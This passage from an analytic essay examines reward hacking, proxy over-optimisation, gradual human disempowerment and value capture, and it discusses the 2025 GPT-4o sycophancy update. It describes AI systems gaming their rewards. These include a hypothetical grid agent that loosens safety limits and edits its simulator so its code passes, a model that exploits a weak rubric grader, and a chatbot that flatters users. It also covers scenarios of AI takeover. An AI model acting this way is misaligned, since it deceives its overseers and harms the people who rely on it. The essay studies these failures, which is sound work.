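Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns one point for the attic and one for the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The kitchen earns nothing, but it matters no more to the owner than either of the other rooms, so the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one.

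Even this proxy fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose that one policy cleans the attic every day and nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The first earns 1 point a day and leaves one room clean. The second averages 0.9 points a day and 1.9 clean rooms. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the owner prefers the second.

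Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it cannot help in choosing between them.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. A stochastic policy can shift these frequencies slightly in almost any direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward rank policies the same way, some small shift raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. This is also true among policies that already score nearly as well as possible, because small shifts are available there too.

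If the policies form a finite list, with gaps between them, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. But a neural network that outputs a probability for each action can vary those probabilities continuously, so the harsher result for continuous policies is closer to practice. The same paper proves a similar result for agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of the world. Such an agent can prefer a plan that is better in its model but worse in reality. In that setting, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative.

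The theorem shows that a proxy and the true objective will disagree somewhere, but not that training will find the disagreement or that it matters. A proxy is hackable if the two disagree about a single pair of policies, however small the difference between them. The definition also makes a dishwashing reward hackable because it would give no credit to a robot that solved climate change instead of washing up, though Skalse and colleagues think a robot is very unlikely to stumble on this while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

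Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a proxy may be wrong about many comparisons and still be worth optimising.

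Designers often reward a system for a narrow task and hope that it will respect everything else people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such a reward is hackable, because it would rank policies differently from a reward that captured those broader values. The practical question is how much people lose when a system exploits the difference.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how optimising a proxy can cause unlimited loss. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person tells a robot about only some of these attributes. The robot keeps improving those, which can reduce the others even though reducing them isn't its goal.

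In one example, two attributes, a and b, must sum to 10. True utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the last. The proxy counts only a.

| a (the proxy) | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

If the world starts at (1, 9), the robot's first steps raise utility because a is in short supply, so someone who checked its work early on would have good reason to trust it. Utility peaks at (5, 5). After that, every step raises the proxy and lowers the utility, which falls to about zero at (9.9, 0.1) and keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero.

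The size of the loss depends on the utility function. With √a + √b, utility falls from 4.47 at (5, 5) to 3.16 at (10, 0), but the loss is bounded. With a + b, nothing is lost, because one attribute fully replaces the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility is certain to fall below any given level under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can sink low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer chose and whichever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns, as in the logarithm, help to satisfy the first condition.

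They apply the model to a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, users gained at first and then lost more than they had gained. The same happened with every other pair of attributes. The simulation used invented utilities, not data from a real platform.

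The theorem is most convincing for attributes that people can't do without. If b is breathable air, no amount of a makes up for losing it, so the logarithm is a fair way to represent its value. The square root is probably closer if b is the variety of videos in a feed. An argument that AI could cause extinction also needs a robot strong enough to reduce b to zero while people watch, which is an assumption built into the model.

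Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but this is difficult if nobody can list the attributes. The second is to change the proxy as the world changes. At (1, 9), a little more a is worth nine times as much as a little more b, so the person asks for a, checks again a little later, and stops the robot at (5, 5). This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, lets people change its instructions, and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed to react for six months.

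A proxy can also fail by including slightly too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that matches the true reward except that it also gives some credit for an intermediate step. If an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and must then spend 1,000 steps earning nothing before it can try again, it averages about 0.1 points a step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each step spent waiting at the halfway stage, just a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent scores best by waiting there for ever. People often make this kind of mistake when they reward progress, as the makers of the boat-racing game did by giving points for targets along the course.

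### Over-optimisation in language models

Utility also rises and then falls in language models, as it does in simple models. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of the experiment, so they used a large reward model in place of the human. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

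They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either one moved the policy, they took d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage that builds up later. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, the gain has fallen to zero.

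The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional noise, and most of β to the extremal effect, as the policy moves towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding extra length well after it stopped improving the answers.

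Over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models and with those trained on more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation worse, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers compared only two sizes. They did not expect their models to be capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. The experiment also left out errors by the human judge, since the gold model was right by definition.

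That experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation even in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

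√min(log M, K)

Improvement is limited by the information in the data or by how far the policy can move, whichever is smaller. Letting the policy move further than the data can support brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √log M by only 1.4.

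The formula fitted the data very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 0.990. With noisy preferences, the logarithm fitted that proxy slightly better than the formula did. The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, but support the exact formula less strongly. The judge was again a model rather than a person.

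The same pattern occurs when models are trained with graders that check answers against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader. Of the criteria the grader newly marked as met, the share rejected by all three stronger judges rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. When the researchers used a stronger grader, the score improved until the end of training.

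A model that loses a quarter of its improvement is still better than it was before training, so by Laidlaw's definition this is not reward hacking. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger optimisation and more capable models widened the gap between proxy and intended reward. Some of these experiments used automatic checkers that accepted answers which broke the task's requirements. Curves from chatbots can't show whether such a gap could ever become a catastrophe.

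### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) noted that none of the papers it reviewed on Goodhart's law addressed which models would be informative about extinction-level harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer, because it defines catastrophe and examines what avoiding one would require.

Marklund and colleagues consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. A reward for curing cancer is an example. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues think that much of the promise of superintelligence depends on consequentialist objectives, because designers can use them to reward results that nobody knows how to achieve. But an agent can also earn the reward by methods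 that the designers didn't think to rule out.

In the model, the true reward for an outcome lies between −1 and 1. Two baselines help to define catastrophe:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best that an agent can achieve with no information about either the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
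- The primordial value, V̄, is the result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. The authors expect it to be near zero, far below V₀, because the agent would rearrange the world for the sake of something arbitrary.

A catastrophe is any performance below V†, a safety threshold between the two baselines. Deaths are not part of the definition. The large gap between the baselines is an assumption, plausible for an agent that can remake the world but much less so for one that answers questions about spreadsheets.

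The paper also describes a more realistic case, in which an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would be too incompetent to get its code accepted.

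Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a safe proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r*:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side, called mutual information, counts the bits. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The function D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

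The last quantity, p, is attainability. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, taken over all the worlds the agent might be in. The highest of these averages is p.

Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

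A simple case shows where the million comes from. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the agent will discover that it can reach only the outcomes in one group. It then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, so the proxy has to be reliable in all million groups, which takes about 2.3 bits per group.

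But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. If people gave only yes-or-no judgements, supplying that much information would still take at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each provides at most one bit. That is more than seven times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. However, developers can also provide information through written principles and the enormous amount of human text from which a language model has already learned, so with these numbers the theorem is no obstacle to a safe proxy.

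Other numbers give very different results:

| Baseline | Attainability | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a quadrillion | 290 terabytes |

Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller only about quadruples the requirement, but each halving of attainability doubles it. A reward model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can contain at most 8 gigabytes of information. It would be provably too small if attainability were below about one in 27 billion.

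Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures. An outcome for a coding agent is the entire record of prompts, data and logs it will ever receive. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, so a safe proxy would require "millions or billions of terabytes".

The first of these figures is doubtful, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 1/2^(16 trillion). The baseline could be that low if nearly every conceivable log is gibberish and gibberish counts as unsafe. But a designer could exclude all the gibberish with one sentence, if the proxy can apply that sentence to cases it has never seen.

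### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible can infer nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second theorem that allows for generalisation. They sort outcomes into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They then argue that allowing for generalisation hardly helps. If the world is deterministic and every outcome in a group is attainable whenever one of them is, then a group is no easier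 to reach than any one of its members, and the bound stays as large as before.

This last condition is hard to accept. Suppose that the logs include the results of fifty coin flips that the agent can't influence. No exact log then has an attainability above 1 in 2⁵⁰, and the first theorem requires about 330 terabytes. But nobody cares how the coins land, so logs that differ only in the flips belong in the same group. Only one sequence of flips occurs in any given world, so the agent can't attain most of the logs in the group, but in every world it may be able to attain one of them. If so, the bound falls from 330 terabytes to 2.3 bits.

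So the size of the bound depends mainly on how many kinds of outcome people value separately, and on how hard it is to predict which of them a capable agent could bring about. Marklund and colleagues don't estimate either number, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. A language model that has learned what people object to may need few extra bits. But a superintelligent agent might reach outcomes so unlike anything in human experience that past judgements are little help in evaluating them. The assumption of independence is less far-fetched for those outcomes.

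The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world. In practice, developers can correct a reward as they watch what a system does. The system can also ask about cases where it is unsure, or learn about people's wishes by observing them. Marklund and colleagues accept that these methods reduce reliance on the original proxy, and call them a promising way to reduce risk without giving up capability. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, corrections help only if they arrive in time.

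A third assumption is that the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. No existing system does this. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a network with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues say such a network does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did. A proof about perfect maximisers applies to the network only to the extent that it pursues its proxy.

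### Patching the proxy and limiting optimisation

Critics can also point out, as Marklund and colleagues concede, that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. For example, OpenAI could have given its boat points for finishing the race.

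Marklund and colleagues reply that designers can patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They describe the difficulty fairly, but do not show that the remaining failures will be catastrophic. Patching fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible or goes unnoticed. A boat going in circles can be noticed and corrected, but loosened safety limits on an electricity grid could go unnoticed until they caused a blackout.

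Developers can also optimise less. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here P is the agent's distribution over policies and P₀ is spread evenly over the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to this harmless starting point, while a large one lets it pursue the proxy. They prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. A proxy that would be catastrophic if fully optimised can thus be useful when optimised moderately. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable λ exists, not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny.

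Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues list it among the alternatives to maximising reward. It limits the risk of disaster by optimising less. It chooses at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of the actions that a trusted policy might take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. If the trusted policy does something disastrous once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 times, even if every disastrous action gets a top score. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit and might choose the disaster every time. The guarantee depends on having a trusted policy, and at a rate of one in 10,000, a system that makes a million decisions could still be expected to cause 100 disasters.

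Language model developers already use a milder version of this idea when they penalise KL divergence from the starting model or stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle sooner, but at a given distance from the starting model it gave the same gold score as stopping early. They also warned that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has changed in ways that matter. A policy can diverge a long way without affecting either reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

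## Harm from measured goals without a takeover

A KL penalty or a quantilizer limits how hard one system pursues one proxy. Neither would help much if the harm came from thousands of companies, government agencies and AI systems each raising their own scores, none of them strong enough to overpower anyone. Some writers on AI think humanity could lose control of its future in this way. They claim that people will hand over control bit by bit, usually for sensible reasons, so they don't need premise 4 of the five-step argument, that an AI system will prevail over people who try to stop it.

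### What human interests are

Whether such a world would be bad for people depends on what their interests are. At least four things could count:

- Preferences: people get what they want.
- Welfare: their lives go well, for instance because they are healthy and have friends.
- Autonomy: they make their own decisions.
- Control over the future: together, they can still change the course their society is on.

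Suppose a town lets an AI system manage everyone's money, meals and appointments. The residents asked for the system and like it, so it satisfies their preferences. It also improves their welfare by reducing their debt and blood pressure. But they no longer decide much for themselves, and after twenty years nobody knows how to run the town's services without the system. In a survey, the residents would say they were very happy with the system, even though they have lost autonomy and control over their future.

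Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define alignment as the degree to which a system gives people what they want. But they would also consider it an enormous loss if people lived as well as they do now but could no longer direct resources towards goals they choose. These two positions are consistent only if people want control itself. Most people probably do, though perhaps less than they want cheap food and good medicine.

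### A world optimised for what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do it by trial and error. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should help. Reducing reported crime is also easier than reducing actual crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with life is easier than helping them live well.

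Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it lets people search an enormous range of strategies for whatever scores best. Human deliberation about the future will gradually have less influence by comparison. At first, people will notice and repair proxies that go wrong. As the systems become more complex, the repairs will become too difficult for unaided people, who will automate them. But an automated repair process needs an easily measured target of its own, so it will have the same problem.

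In the world he describes, companies eventually make their profits mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting people and stealing. Advisers trick investors who want to do some good with their money into thinking they have done it. The police make people feel safe by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

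Christiano described how things might go without estimating how likely each step was. In the comments below the post, he said he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also didn't expect badly specified goals alone to produce killer robots any time soon, because developers could reward systems for actions that look acceptable on video, which killing people does not. He thought the danger of outright violence came from systems that developers had accidentally trained to seek influence, which he discussed in the second half of the post.

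Carl Shulman objected in the same comments that a half-controlled world would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like feeds that maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano had already allowed that the slow phase might last only about a year before machines took over by force. If he is right, a world of bad measures is better seen as the last stage at which people could still prevent a sudden takeover than as an alternative to one.

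### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that needs no coordinated takeover at any stage. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
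3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will earn the rewards more efficiently.
5. Failures spread, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and then grows richer under the new law.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

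The economic part of the argument is that companies make what people want because people can pay, and most people can pay because they work. By the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, so even owners who disliked the trend would have to follow it.

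Governments depend on taxes from people's work. Suppose a government collects £100, of which £80 comes from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a quarter costs it £20, which gives it a strong reason to avoid the policy. If AI companies provide £95 and taxes on wages only £5, the same policy costs £1.25. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that check.

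The comparison with oil states isn't decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and retired people keep their votes and pensions without working. But there is no example yet of a government that needs hardly any people. Norway still needs its citizens for almost everything except oil revenue, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire.

The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems can write, spread and read the material, a harmful ideology might flourish without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training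 data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and companies now usually train their models not to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another only moves the problem from one to the other. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for money, just when it needed them less.

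Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. The step from the first to the second is the weakest part of the argument, because even a small share of a vastly larger economy could feed everyone as long as the law still protected what people owned. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their initial advantage. But the aristocrats did not starve, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment better than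 absolute.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve while people's influence declines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. Mass unemployment or political breakdown could disrupt the supply of chips, electricity and investment that AI development needs. That might stop people's loss of influence before it became permanent, though the people living through the disruption would suffer greatly.

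### Proxy failure and value capture

Institutions pursued bad measures long before AI. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats because they feared plague. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, people released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

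*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) treats the Hanoi scheme as one case of a general process called proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. This creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal unless something counterbalances it. In Hanoi the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the rat catchers.

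| Setting | Goal | Proxy | Who or what is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam War | Victory | Body count | Soldiers |
| Science | Good research | Publication metrics | Researchers |
| Social media | For example, entertainment | Clicks and time on the platform | Videos and posts |
| Mate choice | A fit mate | A sexual signal, such as a peacock's tail | Displaying animals |

Proxy failure supports the claim that harm can come about without malice, because it can happen without anyone intending it. Peahens select for impressive tails whether or not peacocks mean to impress them, and a video can be addictive although it has no intentions. But the theory covers cases as different as peacocks and the Vietnam War, so it is little help in predicting how bad any particular failure will be. John and colleagues also use the term when a proxy diverges only partly from its goal, so a school that teaches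 somewhat too much to the test counts as a proxy failure even if its pupils learn a good deal.

Some of the gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that whoever runs a competition has to judge it with limited time and money. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it, but that information arrives years too late.

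A bad measure does more lasting damage if the people who use it stop wanting anything else. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera on a European holiday because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners with a friend when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

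He calls this value capture. It has three parts:

- A person or group has rich or still-developing values.
- Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number.
- The simplified version, unaltered, comes to dominate their decisions.

Using a measure does not by itself amount to value capture. A runner who counts her steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels any better is still deciding for herself whether the count is useful. Value capture can happen without people changing what they say they value. An academic may sincerely say that she wants to find the truth but judge each of her papers by its citations.

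Nguyen's main evidence is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how American law schools changed after *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Some schools had specialised in legal research and others in serving poor communities. A school that kept such a mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions. The schools may have been responding to incentives without changing what they valued. Most applicants, however, seemed to care directly about attending the "best" school, as the rankings defined it, whereas earlier applicants had been more likely to ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to become.

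Many people adopt such measures willingly, and Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. A clear target can help someone who struggles to exercise. But he argues that people flourish when they adjust their values to their own experience, and that a value designed for easy counting across a large institution isn't tailored to any particular person, even if that person chose it.

Value capture matters to Christiano's argument because it relies on a gap between what people want and what they get. If people come to want what they get, their preferences are satisfied and they have no reason to object. Someone who measures human interests by preferences alone would have to call this a success. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that technologies as well as institutions can supply the simplified values. An AI system that millions of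 people consult every day could therefore plausibly do so too.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

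A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

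Adding a useful new signal can reverse which behaviour training strengthens, even if no individual signal gets worse. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if user feedback is added with equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The frank answer stays ahead only if the primary signal has more than two-thirds of the weight.

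OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The new model generally did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests checked for it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later said this was "the wrong call".

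The company finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The case is still a good real example of Christiano's contrast between what pleases people and what helps them. Nothing in the account suggests that the model sought reward or knew about the thumbs-up button. The only warning before release came from people who couldn't quantify their concerns. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when its user trials look good. That is probably a more important change than its earlier plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is another proxy.

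### Whether people would correct bad measures

The ChatGPT case also supports the objection that people notice bad measures and replace them, as OpenAI did within a few days. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a system that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. People would quickly see what it was doing and would have to patch it many times before it found a trick they missed.

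The commenter found this reassuring, but people can fix only the problems they notice. Flattery was easy to notice because users could read it on their screens. People might take years to notice that a system had made them worse at judging news or managing money, and by then they might rely on the same system to detect the problem. But people could also use AI to look for such effects, and they will have better tools than the officials in Hanoi did. Christiano's argument requires these tools to fail too, which is possible, but he does not show that they would.

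Another objection is that none of this is new. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes without AI. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier institutions, however cruel, still needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. This is a good answer if AI makes people almost entirely unnecessary. But if people remain necessary for even a few essential jobs, they keep some bargaining power, as they did in the past.

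Competition and law might also correct the problem. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about people who hire agents to act for them. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom would do better with cleverer advisers, not worse. He thinks anyone who claims AI is different should have to show why.

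One possible answer comes from Hanson's own summary of the research, which is that agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate. AI systems might do both unusually well, since people can't follow much of their work and many of them may be copies of one model. The young monarch also benefits from laws and courts run by adults other than the advisers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work too. Hanson is right that cleverness alone doesn't make an agent dangerous, so the argument must depend on these other conditions.

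Competition can make a bad measure harder to abandon. The law schools that kept to their own missions lost donations to those that chased the rankings. A law could help by binding every competitor at once, but governments also compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule when it costs them more money to follow.

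### Telling a bad measure from a loss of control

Most bad measures waste effort or cause harm that people can later stop. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said people might be unable to reverse their dependence on AI because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them from trying. Value capture could also prevent a reversal, because people might no longer see anything to reverse.

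| Case | Do people see the failure? | Do they have an alternative? | Could anything stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi rat bounty | Yes | Yes, ending the scheme | No |
| Law school rankings | Some do | Not for one school acting alone | Pressure from competitors |
| ChatGPT update | Yes, within days | Yes, the previous version | No |
| Late stage of Christiano's story | Perhaps not | No | Yes, the systems themselves |

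The size of the harm doesn't determine whether people have lost control. A measure could cause thousands of deaths and still be easy to abolish, and the town in the example above could lose control without anyone being worse off at first.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take the work back. A company that lets AI make every purchasing decision might still have staff who could resume the work the next day, while a company that delegates only the maintenance of its payment system might find that none of its staff understand it. A company could test this by switching the system off for a week while its staff still remember how to do the work.

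## Why an agent might seize its own reward signal

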